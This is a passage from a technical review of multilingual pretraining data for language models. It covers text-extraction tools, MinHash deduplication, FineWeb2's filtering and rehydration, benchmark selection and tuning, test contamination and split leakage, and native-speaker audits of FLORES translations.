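| Average on standard English tasks | 42.6 | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Questions about tables | 11.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
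| Writing short programs | 18.1 | 18.6 | 16.1 |

The averages on standard tasks are close, and the order isn't stable. In single runs with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, resiliparse scored 28.5, jusText 29.3 and trafilatura 29.6. Li and colleagues then trained that model three times each for two of the extractors. The means and standard deviations were 28.3 ± 0.7 for resiliparse and 28.6 ± 1.0 for trafilatura, so trafilatura's 1.1-point lead in the single runs was mostly chance. They didn't repeat the jusText runs or any run with the larger model. In *DataComp-LM*, which used the same model size and a similar average, the gap between WET files and either extractor was more than three points, which is too large to attribute mostly to chance.

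The pages added for the table questions were selected by their raw HTML, before extraction, and had to contain data tables with headers and regular columns. They made up 20% of the training text. The test, WikiTableQuestions, requires the model to find facts in a table. Adding pages extracted with jusText made almost no difference compared with training on twice as many tokens without them, which gave a score of 1.1, because jusText had generally removed the tables. trafilatura converted tables to a text format with column markers but sometimes lost the contents of the cells. resiliparse kept the contents and separated them with spaces, but sometimes ran columns together.

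Resiliparse had the best score in nearly all of the seven table formats the team tried, so its lead probably doesn't come from the test suiting its way of writing tables. The team couldn't rule out other causes, such as differences in the text around the tables. Each result comes from a single run, but the eight-point gap is far larger than the variation seen on the standard tasks.

jusText looks about as good as the other extractors on those standard tasks. However, a benchmark without tables cannot show that the extractor deleted the tables, nor can an English benchmark show that an extractor deleted most of the Polish text.

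Li and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on only a quarter of the usual crawl, so it had to repeat the same text many times. With resiliparse alone, the model went through the text 15 times and scored 30.8. With pages pooled from all three extractors and a slightly looser quality filter, it went through the text about nine times and scored 33.5. Pooling made little difference with the full crawl. Developers of a Swahili model are always short of text, so they might gain more from using several extractors than developers of an English one, but this experiment was in English.

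### A language model as the extractor

*AICC* and *Dripper* both compare the block-labelling extractor with trafilatura in a training experiment. The two teams overlap, come from the same Shanghai laboratory, and built the extractor they tested. The two papers give identical scores, so they almost certainly report the same experiment.

Researchers extracted text from the same two Common Crawl snapshots with the new extractor and with trafilatura, applied identical filters, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 62 billion tokens from each. On 13 English benchmarks, the model trained on the new extractor's text averaged 50.82% and the one trained on trafilatura's text 49.74%, a gap of 1.08 points. The gain was largest in general knowledge (1.93 points) and much smaller in reasoning (0.49) and reading comprehension (0.35).

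Ma and colleagues also give the averages at 15 stages of training. The new extractor was ahead at 14 of them, which suggests a real advantage. But at 54.5 billion tokens the two were almost equal, at 49.61% and 49.65%, because the new extractor's average had dropped by 0.8 points since the previous measurement, and it rose by a full point at the next. The final gap of 1.08 points is about as large as these swings, and there appears to have been only one run per extractor.

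Foley's test is an outside check on the extractor itself. It scores extractors by F1, calculated from the words that the extracted text and the correct text share. The block-labelling model scored 82.7, resiliparse 79.7, trafilatura 79.1 and jusText 70.7. The model led trafilatura by 0.4 points on articles and by 22 points on forums, where trafilatura loses many posts. Liu and colleagues report an overall lead over trafilatura of 24 points on the laboratory's own test set, but they used a different scoring rule. Foley also developed a rival extractor, which came first with 85.9, and so has a stake in the outcome.

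Accuracy of this kind is a poor guide to training results. When Ma and colleagues scored how well each tool preserves the structure of tables, trafilatura got 0.34 out of 1 and resiliparse 0.02. Yet the model trained on resiliparse's text was far better at answering questions about tables. The structure score falls when a table's rows and columns are no longer marked, but a model can apparently learn a good deal from the words and numbers alone. *A New Proposal for Evaluating Web Page Cleaning Tools* reports a similar mismatch in five languages between the accuracy of the cleaned text and how well language-processing software later worked on it.

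### Pages in other languages

*DataComp-LM*, *Beyond a Single Extractor*, *AICC* and *Dripper* report scores on English tasks, even though the AICC corpus is multilingual. For other languages, the evidence comes from tests that compare extracted text with a correct version, without training a language model.

Extractors often do worse outside English. *Don't read, just look* (2021) reports that the reader modes of Firefox and Chrome worked on an English page but failed on Russian and Japanese pages with a similar subject and layout. Barbaresi and Lejeune (2020), in *Out-of-the-Box and Into the Ditch*, compared open-source tools on Chinese, English, Greek, Polish and Russian pages. The results varied enough that they advise choosing a tool to suit the language. They link the variation to differences in page layout between languages or countries.

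Stopword rules can also fail on languages other than English. If the poultry guide is in Swahili and jusText uses its English list, it will find almost no matches for words like "the" and "of". It will then remove the long paragraph as boilerplate, along with the heading, which no longer has any content after it. With a Swahili list, which includes words like "na" ("and") and "ya" ("of"), jusText may keep the paragraph. It comes with lists for many languages, including Swahili, but a minimum stopword share that suits English may still be too strict, because Swahili often expresses in one word what English says in several, as in "anayetaga" ("that lays"). In Chinese and Japanese, software that expects spaces between words can't count stopwords at all.

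Xu and colleagues tested extractors on ClueWeb22 pages in ten languages, seven of which appear below. The figures are F1 scores calculated over page blocks. The team's own extractor, NeuScraper, is a small neural network trained only on English pages.

| Language | jusText | trafilatura | NeuScraper |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43.0 | 62.4 | 73.0 |
| English | 22.2 | 61.1 | 83.9 |
| Dutch | 12.8 | 59.9 | 68.1 |
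| Spanish | 2.1 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| Polish | 0.8 | 53.0 | 64.6 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Japanese | 0.5 | 67.1 | 73.8 |

trafilatura, which depends less on wording, is fairly steady across languages. jusText nearly fails in most of them, but this probably says more about the settings than about the method. The paper doesn't name the stopword list. The order of the scores, with German first, then English and Dutch, is what one would expect if jusText had used a German list for every page. Its English score is also far below the 70.7 in Foley's test, although the two tests use different pages and scoring rules. The table is therefore better evidence of what the wrong list can do than of how well jusText handles Spanish with a Spanish one.

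NeuScraper scores highest in every language, but its scores are 10 to 19 points lower outside English. Part of its lead comes from training on labels from the same search-engine system that supplied the test's correct answers. The extractor in *Dripper* was trained on about 485,000 English pages, 487,000 Chinese pages and 50,000 in all other languages combined, so its accuracy in a language like Swahili is hard to predict.

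Because jusText needs a stopword list for each language, developers also have to identify a page's language before extracting its text, which reverses the usual order. *The Pile* (2021), an English corpus, ran a language classifier on the raw HTML and passed only the English pages to jusText. In a multilingual pipeline that did the same, a page with the wrong language label would get the wrong stopword list, and jusText might delete good text.

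## Training experiments on deduplication and filtering

Researchers test deduplication and quality filters the same way they test extractors, by training models on different versions of a corpus. Neither step checks for test items, and some methods may increase how often those items appear in training.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them word by word. Suppose two very short documents read "Hens lay eggs every day of the year" and "Hens lay eggs every day of the week". Between them they contain five different runs of five words, or 5-grams:

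- hens lay eggs every day (in both)
- lay eggs every day of (in both)
- eggs every day of the (in both)
- every day of the year (in one)
- every day of the week (in one)

The number of shared 5-grams divided by the number of different ones is the Jaccard similarity, *s*. Here it is 3/5, or 0.6.

A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program applies one hash function to every 5-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Each of the five 5-grams above is equally likely to have the smallest number. If a shared 5-gram has it, both documents keep the same number, and otherwise they keep different ones. Three of the five are shared, so the two numbers match with probability 0.6, which is *s*. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.

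Comparing every pair of signatures would take far too long for billions of documents, so the program links two documents if they have an identical bucket, which is one of the 14 groups of eight numbers described earlier. All eight numbers in a bucket agree with probability *s*⁸, so the probability that at least one bucket matches is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This is about 21% for the two hen sentences and 92% at *s* = 0.8. If documents A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other.

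The share of documents removed seems to depend less on the details of the program than on the pages. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes an Armenian corpus, compares this recipe with another program that used runs of 30 characters instead of five words. The two programs marked 22.4% and 23.5% of the 5.8 million documents for removal, and they gave the same result for 99.2% of documents in a sample of 100,000. But the same recipe removed only 0.9% of a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. The paper attributes the difference to Armenian news sites.

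### Why test items survive

Suppose two web pages each contain 1,000 distinct 5-grams, and both quote the same 54-word test question. The question has 50 5-grams, so the pages share 50 out of 1,950, and *s* is about 0.026. The chance that MinHash links them is less than three in a trillion, so both pages stay in the corpus. MinHash would link them only if most of their other text also matched, as it would on two mirrors of one quiz site, and even then one copy would stay in the corpus.

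A translation shares almost no 5-grams with its original, and FineWeb2's pipeline deduplicates each language separately, so it would never treat the English and Swahili versions of the hen question as copies.

Some developers also search for repeated passages. *Olmo 3* describes three rounds of deduplication. Removing exact copies eliminated 66% of documents, MinHash reduced the remaining 12.7 billion to 9.8 billion, and a suffix array cut that to 9.7 billion. A suffix array is a sorted index of a text that reveals long passages repeated word for word, even on pages that otherwise differ. It could catch a quoted test question, but only one longer than the minimum match length. Developers who want to remove test items from a corpus usually search for them directly, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a separate scan that does this.

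### A warning from English

Early research favoured deduplication. *SEDD* (2025), a paper on faster deduplication software, cites a 2022 study in which Lee and colleagues found that deduplication made models better at predicting held-out text. *SEDD* also notes that near-copies shared between the training and test parts of a dataset inflate scores, a form of split leakage. In the FineWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues cite further work linking deduplication to less memorisation of training text. They expected removing copies across their whole English corpus to raise scores.

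FineWeb draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots, each from a separate crawl. Its developers started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing pages that matched a page in a newer one. This global deduplication cut the corpus from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots. Models with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of the result, scored little better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

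To find out why, the team trained two models on text from a single late 2013 snapshot. One was trained on the tenth of the text that had survived global deduplication, and the other on the text that had been removed, after clearing out copies within it. The model trained on the removed text was better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

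Global deduplication can increase the share of junk in a corpus. Suppose each of ten snapshots contains the same 90 good pages and ten junk pages found in no other snapshot. Before deduplication, 10% of the pages are junk. Global deduplication reduces the 900 copies of good pages to 90 but keeps all 100 junk pages, so junk makes up 53% of the corpus. Removing copies only within each snapshot leaves the share at 10%.

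Penedo and colleagues switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb, a strong English corpus at the time. The team suggested that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

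This kind of deduplication leaves many copies in place. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state-media articles deduplicated this way, in which 79 million English articles came from only 21 million web addresses. A quiz page that stayed online unchanged for years could likewise be in FineWeb dozens of times, along with any test questions on it.

*Primus* (2025), a paper on training data for cybersecurity models, reports a case in which removing copies across snapshots did help. The paper's own filter had selected 1.21 billion high-scoring tokens of FineWeb text, and deduplication reduced them to 0.23 billion. An existing model with eight billion parameters scored clearly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity after training on the deduplicated text than after training on a random 0.23 billion tokens of the original selection. This is consistent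 with the FineWeb result, because the filter had probably removed most of the unique junk already, and with so little text, copies take up room that different pages could have filled.

### Deduplication in nine languages

In their 2025 FineWeb2 paper, Penedo and colleagues tested each step of their pipeline in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They trained a separate 1.46-billion-parameter model for each language and setting. Despite their earlier warning, they deduplicated each language globally. They also recorded how many documents each cluster of duplicates had contained, and later used these counts to repeat some of the pages, a step they call rehydration.

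The table gives average scores, corrected for guessing, for the six languages with detailed results. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens, and each column adds a step to the one before.

| Language | Language identification | Deduplication | Filters | Rehydration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
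| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

Deduplication alone changed the score by between −0.3 and +1.5 points. The change had no visible relation to the amount of text available in a language. French, Chinese and Russian all have plenty of text, and their scores changed by −0.3, +0.6 and +1.5 points. Filters added between 0.9 and 3.9 points, and rehydration added between 1.0 and 1.8.

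With one model per cell, small differences mean little. Shorter runs from the same project give an idea of the noise. The team trained two Arabic models on almost the same text, removing the 5.0% of documents with the lowest language-identification scores for one and the lowest 5.4% for the other. The models scored 15.4 and 16.1. In Turkish, removing 5.0% and 6.1% led to scores of 10.3 and 9.3. Noise may be smaller in the longer runs, but most deduplication effects are no larger than these differences. The evidence for filters and rehydration is stronger because each raised the score in all six languages.

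The averages also hide gains on some tests and losses on others. In French, deduplication raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, from 26.8 to 29.7. It lowered the score on X-CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, from 22.5 to 18.2.

Other recent multilingual work doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) pooled five to seven web corpora each for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and removed near-copies across them, which eliminated 41% to 45% of the tokens. It trained models on the deduplicated pool, on the best single corpus for each language, and on a "matched" subset of pages that at least two corpora contained. It did not train a model on the pool with its copies left in.

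| Language | Best single corpus | Pooled, deduplicated | Matched subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.4 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Turkish | 19.4 | 20.3 | 20.4 |

The differences are at most one point, although the matched subset kept its Arabic lead through most of training. Alrashed and Orabona regard agreement between corpora as independent votes for a page's quality, but the votes are not fully independent because the pool includes both mC4 and CulturaX, which was made by merging mC4 with another corpus.

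Oepen and colleagues report that after HPLT 3.0 switched to global deduplication, the number of languages in which Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents fell from more than 20 to seven. But adult and betting content became more prominent in some languages, which is consistent with FineWeb's warning. Models trained on the new release scored higher on average, but the gain can't be attributed to deduplication because the team had also added much more raw data and changed the extraction settings and the language classifier.

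### Filters that adapt to the language

The filters in FineWeb2 use different limits for each language. For language identification, Penedo and colleagues trained models on text above various confidence thresholds. Thresholds above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian. For Swahili, a threshold of only 0.3 removed 64% of the documents and raised the model's score from 8.8 to 10.9. The team then set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median confidence score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. These thresholds fell within the best range for all of the nine languages except Chinese and Hindi.

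The quality filters needed a similar adjustment. Suppose an English rule removes pages whose average word length is more than two standard deviations above the English mean. The German version could use a limit two standard deviations above the German mean. Alternatively, it could remove the same share of pages as the English rule, or the most extreme 10%. The team tried such methods on three groups of rules, using either Wikipedia or crawled text to calculate the limits. Testing 23 settings in nine languages required training 207 models, each on 29 billion tokens.

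They then ranked the settings in each language and averaged the ranks to reduce noise. Using no filter had the worst average rank in all three groups. For the rules against repetition, unchanged English limits had an average rank of 4.2, compared with 2.2 for the best adapted method. They did not train models with English limits for the other two groups, because they excluded any setting that removed more than 75% of the text in some language or removed nothing.

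Automatic adjustment can fail when the reference text is faulty. One filter requires a page to contain at least two of the language's most common words, and the team derived the word lists from Wikipedia. The list for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers, included many English words because small Wikipedias contain untranslated English articles. About two terabytes of text passed as Dagbani, most of it English and German. After the team cleaned the Wikipedias and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of that text.

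Most of the small languages lack the text and tests needed for training experiments, so the evidence for them comes from audits. Native speakers read 2,000 documents each in three languages, before and after the word-list filter for wrong-language text. The share in the right language rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian and from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, an Iranian language, but only from 2% to 4% for Moroccan Arabic.

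Stricter filtering doesn't always produce a better model. Oepen and colleagues scored each document in HPLT 3.0 for quality, then trained one Spanish model on the lowest-scoring documents, one on the highest-scoring documents and one on a random sample. The model trained on the lowest-scoring documents did clearly worse, but the one trained on the highest-scoring documents did not clearly outperform the one trained on the random sample. They suggest that the highest-scoring documents may lack variety.

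### Rehydration

Rehydration puts some of the copies back. Penedo and colleagues calculated the share of documents their quality filters removed at each cluster size. In French, the share was highest for pages with no copies or very many copies, and lower in between. Most other languages they checked had a similar pattern. This seems reasonable, since useful pages tend to stay online through several crawls, junk often exists only once, and the pages with the most copies tend to be templates or spam.

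The team turned these shares into weights. Documents from the cluster size with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in the training text, those from cluster sizes with removal rates above the overall average appear once, and the rest get a weight in between. For example, if the filters remove 60% of all documents but only 40% at the best cluster size, linear interpolation would give a cluster size with a 50% removal rate a weight of about 5.5.

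Rehydration could also multiply test items, although this is inferred from how the method works, not measured. A tidy quiz page that several crawls collected tends to get a high weight. The increase would usually be less than tenfold, because other pages are repeated too. For example, if rehydration expands a deduplicated corpus from 100 billion tokens to 400 billion, a model trained for 350 billion tokens would train on a page with weight 10 about nine times, compared with three or four times without rehydration. It would train on a page with weight 1 about once.

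A model for a smaller language may be trained on the same test item several times even without rehydration. FineWeb2's Thai part has about 25 billion words, or roughly 47 billion tokens at the tokens-per-word rate the team measured on Wikipedia, so a run of 350 billion tokens would go through it about seven times. How much this repetition raises a score depends on what the model retains, which only experiments with known test items in the training data can measure.

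### How developers choose the tests

All these results depend on which tests the developers use. Many tests are too hard for a small model early in training, so its scores stay near chance whatever corpus it trained on. Penedo and colleagues examined 197 candidate tasks for FineWeb2 and kept 84. They selected the tasks using models trained on other corpora, such as mC4 and CulturaX, so they could not choose tasks because FineWeb2 did well on them.

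They used three criteria. First, scores had to improve fairly steadily during training, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.5 between training progress and score. They did not apply this limit strictly, since the Swahili version of the reading test Belebele is on the final list with a correlation of 0.44. Second, to measure noise, they trained four models on unfiltered crawl text with different random seeds, and required the average score to be at least 20 times the standard deviation across the four. They relaxed this limit for tasks in which the model writes its own answer. Third, the best model had to beat guessing by at least three standard deviations.

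These criteria make a test sensitive to differences between corpora, but they don't establish that it measures the right thing. A test whose items are in the crawl could meet all three, because a model that is memorising the answers also improves steadily and beats guessing. The criteria also favour tasks that small models can learn early. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider cultural fit, which translated tests often lack.

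The overall score is the average of four category scores, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, and each category score is the average of its tasks. In French, the translated HellaSwag is the only task in its category, so it accounts for a quarter of the overall score. Its rise from 29.7 to 35.8 contributed about 1.5 of the 3.9 points that the French model gained from filtering.

### Tuning a corpus to its benchmarks

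A developer who tries many versions of a corpus and keeps the one with the best scores will end up with a corpus that suits those tests. Part of the gain will be luck, and part may come from text that resembles the test items in style or subject. Like contamination, this makes scores a poorer guide to what the model can do on other tasks, but it can happen even if the corpus contains no test items.

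Penedo and colleagues used benchmark scores to choose FineWeb's English filters. Models trained on C4, an older corpus, did better on HellaSwag, so the team adopted most of C4's filters to close the gap. To design more filters, they compared two versions of the 2013 snapshot. Based on the models' benchmark scores, they treated the globally deduplicated version as low-quality text and the separately deduplicated version as high-quality text. They derived 16 candidate filters from the differences and kept the three that raised the average score most. Together, these three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point.

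FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value, shows how much the choice of training text can favour some tests. Training on it instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on the exam questions of MMLU, and from 46% to 57% on the school science questions of ARC. The classifier kept a larger share of the pages about education and history than of those about business, entertainment and travel. The filtered corpus is therefore better for exam questions, but not necessarily for other uses, such as helping someone book a hotel.

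Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested this kind of tuning directly, in English. They measured how closely a corpus matches a benchmark by word frequencies alone. If *Q*(*w*) is the share of the word *w* in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its share in the corpus, the measure is

−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

summed over the benchmark's vocabulary. It is low when the words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. The team ranked the documents of an existing corpus by how much they helped to lower this number for seven benchmarks. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the ranking, or from the whole corpus, with three runs for each.

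On the DCLM corpus, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose each time selection became stricter, by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the measure. Accuracy on four other tasks showed no such trend. A developer who looked only at the seven benchmarks would conclude that the corpus had improved in general.

Penedo and colleagues trained models in five additional languages to check whether FineWeb2 had become too closely tuned to the nine test languages. The table gives the overall scores after 100 billion tokens.

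| Language | FineWeb2 | CulturaX | HPLT 2.0 | Unfiltered Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.0 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Indonesian | 20.3 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Italian | 18.6 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 21.8 | 18.0 | 13.6 | 16.1 |
| Vietnamese | 21.1 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 17.1 |

FineWeb2 came first in three of the five new languages and nearly tied with HPLT 2.0 in German. It also beat unfiltered text in all five, by 2.4 to 5.7 points, so the pipeline works beyond the languages used to design it. It reportedly beat earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of all 14 languages tested. Some corpora that specialists built for a single language still did better.

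The check is weaker evidence about tuning to particular tests, because all eight German benchmarks also appear, in other languages, among those used to design the pipeline. Several are translations of the same English questions. In Vietnamese, FineWeb2 led HPLT 2.0 by 1.4 points overall but was behind in reading comprehension and general knowledge. Its lead came from HellaSwag, again the only task in its category, and from X-COPA, a common-sense test.

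The order changes with other tests and languages. Oepen and colleagues selected 26 of 127 tasks in seven European languages, favoring tests written in the language itself. Models trained on MADLAD-400 came first, followed by those trained on HPLT 3.0, while those trained on FineWeb2 and HPLT 2.0 were about level. The team repeated smaller corpora uniformly, without rehydration, which may have put FineWeb2 at a disadvantage. They cannot explain why MADLAD-400, which is older and much smaller, did best.

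Some filters are trained directly on benchmark items. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a classifier for each language to recognise well-structured, informative pages in FineWeb2. Their examples of good text included chatbot conversations, instructions, and questions from MMLU and Include, a set of exam questions in 44 languages. Random FineWeb2 pages were the examples of poor text. With as little as 15% of the training tokens, a one-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pages matched the MMLU score of a model trained on the corpus without this selection.

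Such a gain may come partly from better text and partly from text that looks like an exam. The language model doesn't train on the example questions, but the classifier is likely to give a high score to a web page that quotes one of them. If a filter keeps a tenth of all text but every page that quotes a test item, those items become ten times as frequent in the remaining text. Messmer and colleagues recognise that their method could increase contamination and examined the effect. Because of this risk, overlap in quality-filtered data should be checked with direct searches.

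## What inspections of the benchmarks have found

A benchmark is far smaller than a corpus, so people can read much of it and trace how its makers built it. Such inspections have found the same article in a dataset's training and test sets, translations that change the answer to a question, and test items in the wrong language. Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them.

### How much evidence each language has

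Uppadhyay and colleagues surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks. Many benchmarks bundle older datasets, so the team counted the distinct datasets inside them and found 242, covering 219 languages. A language model extracted the details from each benchmark's paper, and people checked its output.

The 56% figure for translated material given earlier is a share of dataset–language pairs, so a reading test in 40 languages counts 40 times. Of these pairs, 36% were written in the language itself and 8% were partly adapted. Of the datasets themselves, only 35% are translations from English and 53% are original. The shares differ because translated datasets tend to cover more languages.

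Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, examined 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks involved no translation. They counted papers and excluded datasets for machine translation, so their figure is compatible with the 56%. They also compared benchmark scores with human judgments of the same models. For Chinese, human judgments had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on an exam benchmark written in Chinese, and of 0.47 and 0.49 with scores on translated equivalents. But MGSM, a set of translated maths problems, was among the tests with the highest correlations, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.85.

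Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 of the datasets in the survey by Uppadhyay and colleagues, while many languages appear in only one. The number of such languages is unclear because the paper puts their share at 36% or 37% (about 80 of 219 languages) but also gives a count of 48, which is 22%. The datasets also cover fewer kinds of task in low-resource languages, typically one to three, compared with a median of 14 for the ten languages with the most resources.

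When a language has only one test dataset, there are no other results to check it against. If a model scores about 60% on five Hindi tests and 95% on a sixth, someone will probably check the sixth for errors. If a model scores 95% on the only test in another language, it may be good at the language or it may have trained on the test items. A low score is just as ambiguous, because the model may be weak or the answer key may be wrong. If the dataset is found to be faulty, no evidence remains of how well the model handles that language.

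According to *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), FLORES+ is the only translation benchmark that includes Esperanto. To compensate, the researchers had one person per direction rate 100 translations. FLORES+ uses the same sentences for more than 200 languages, so a fault in the English sentences affects every language.

### The same article in training and test

Split leakage across languages can occur when a dataset has several language versions of each article and its makers split each language into training and test parts separately. Suppose an article about hens exists in English, Swahili and Comorian, and the makers randomly put 80% of the articles in each language in the training part. If the Swahili version is in the test part, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the other two is in the training part.

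Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues (2021) found this fault in their own dataset, *CrossSum*, and measured its effect. The task was to read an article in one language and summarize it in another. They started from XL-Sum, a collection of BBC news articles with summaries in 45 languages. The BBC often covers a story in several languages, so they used software to match summaries across languages that had nearly the same meaning. This gave 1.68 million article-summary pairs in more than 1,500 language combinations.

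At first they kept XL-Sum's training and test split. They trained a model to summarise articles from any language into one target language, and scored it with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. For example, "hens lay eggs in spring" shares two of its four word pairs with "hens lay eggs every day", so it scores 50 out of 100.

The model scored around 40 for many language pairs and as high as 60 for some, whereas earlier work on XL-Sum had reported scores between 10 and 20. The team looked at the output and found that many summaries were identical to the references. Suppose a Bengali and a Japanese article report the same story, and both are paired with the same English summary. If the Bengali article is in the training part and the Japanese one in the test part, the model has already trained on the exact summary it is tested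 on and only needs to recognise the story.

To repair the dataset, Bhattacharjee and colleagues linked all matching articles into groups and put each group entirely into one split. They also removed summaries within a language that meant almost the same thing. Models trained on the new splits no longer had unusually high scores, and the team found no exact copies in the models' output. They don't report how many items had leaked. The 10–20 range comes from summarising within one language, so it is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that leakage added 20 points or more for many language pairs.

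WikiLingua, a dataset of how-to articles and their summaries in 18 languages, is a weaker case because nobody reports scores before and after repair. The original paper, *WikiLingua* (2020), describes moving English articles to the test set to prevent overlap if they were versions of a test article in one of four other languages or shared its topic. This put about 72,000 English examples in the test set and left about 69,000 for training and development. *The GEM Benchmark* (2021), a collection of text-generation tasks, split WikiLingua again to avoid overlaps between languages and added training data in 13 more languages, but doesn't give the number of overlaps. *GEMv2* (2022) notes that the original release had a split for only four language pairs, so users of the other languages had to make their own.

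Other datasets avoid the problem in different ways:

- **By item.** *EXAMS* (2020), a set of school exam questions, keeps all versions of a question in the same part when models train on several languages. *PMIndiaSum* (2023), which covers languages of India, reserves the 232 articles that exist in every language for validation and testing.
- **By website.** *MFAQ* (2021), a collection of frequently asked questions, gives the example of expedia.fr in training and expedia.es in validation. Its validation part includes only sites that appear in one language.
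- **By date.** *MLSUM* (2020), a collection of news articles, uses those from 2010 to 2018 for training and those from 2019 for validation and testing. This works for most news, since reports of an event appear at about the same time in every language, but it wouldn't work for how-to guides.

Like other split leakage, overlap between languages raises scores only for models that train on the dataset itself.

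### Duplicates and wrong-language text in crawled tests

The articles in MLSUM came from newspapers' online archives, and the dataset contained some crawling errors. GEM removed items whose input text was identical to another's, and used a language classifier to find items in the wrong language. This removed 147 German examples (0.06%) and 7,417 Spanish ones (2.5%). GEM doesn't report how many of these were duplicates or how many were in the test set, and it gives no scores from before the cleaning.

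Duplicates within the test set mostly add noise, while copies of test items in the training set raise the score. An item in the wrong language usually lowers it. For example, if a Catalan article and its summary are labeled as Spanish, a good Spanish summary from the model will share few words with the Catalan reference. At the rates found in MLSUM, this can't matter much. Even if 2.5% of test items scored zero, a score of 20 would drop only to 19.5.

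Boilerplate can also end up in test items. PMIndiaSum used a parser written specifically for the government website it crawled, to exclude anything that wasn't part of an article. Writing a parser for each site is impractical for a dataset like MFAQ, which draws on many sites.

### Where the sentences in FLORES-200 come from

FLORES-200, now maintained as FLORES+, is a translation test set with the same sentences in 204 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes how professionals translated 3,001 English sentences, about a third each from Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (travel guides). Of these sentences, 2,009 are public.

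The translators had to be native speakers with at least two years of experience. Separate reviewers checked their work and sent some translations back for correction. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which describes the previous version, reports that reviewers counted errors such as misspellings, omissions, mistranslations and unnatural wording, and that a language needed a quality score of at least 90 out of 100 to pass.

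The English sentences were on the web before the benchmark existed, on the kind of site that crawlers collect. This matters most for translation into English. When a model translates the Swahili version of a Wikivoyage sentence, the reference is the original English sentence, which may well be in the model's training data. A model that has memorised that sentence could reproduce it without being able to translate all of the Swahili. The advantage is probably smaller for translation into Swahili, because the reference translation was written for the benchmark.

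Definitions differ on whether training on a benchmark's source pages counts as contamination. Such training could raise scores whether or not it counts, but these papers don't measure by how much. A test built from Wikimedia sites may also overstate a model's ability because Wikipedia supplies much of the crawled text in many small languages, so the test uses a style that the model handles better than that of conversation or local news. Wu and colleagues found that 9.6% of the benchmarks in their survey drew on Wikipedia.

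### What native speakers found in FLORES

In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had one native speaker of each of four languages check the first 50 sentences of the public development set, using the original error categories. One of the languages was Jinghpaw, which is spoken in northern Myanmar.

| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Critical errors | Quality score |
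|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 |

A critical error makes a translation unusable. In one Jinghpaw example, the English sentence is about police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up. In the translation, people are told to organise the houses that blocked the way.

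The scores are all well below the pass mark of 90, but they aren't directly comparable with it because the exact FLORES formula is unpublished. Taguchi and colleagues gave each sentence three points if it was correct, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical error, then divided the total by the maximum possible. With a second formula, which counts errors per word, Asante Twi scored 94 and the other three languages scored between 71 and 86.

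Each language had only one judge, and some of the errors are matters of convention. In South Azerbaijani, 29 sentences had spelling errors, many of them a missing invisible character that separates letters within a word. Writers vary in how they use it. The Japanese counts are also inconsistent, since only 16 sentences were not fully correct but 25 were labeled "untranslated text". The Jinghpaw result is harder to dismiss, because 22 of the 50 sentences contained mistranslations and 20 left out information.

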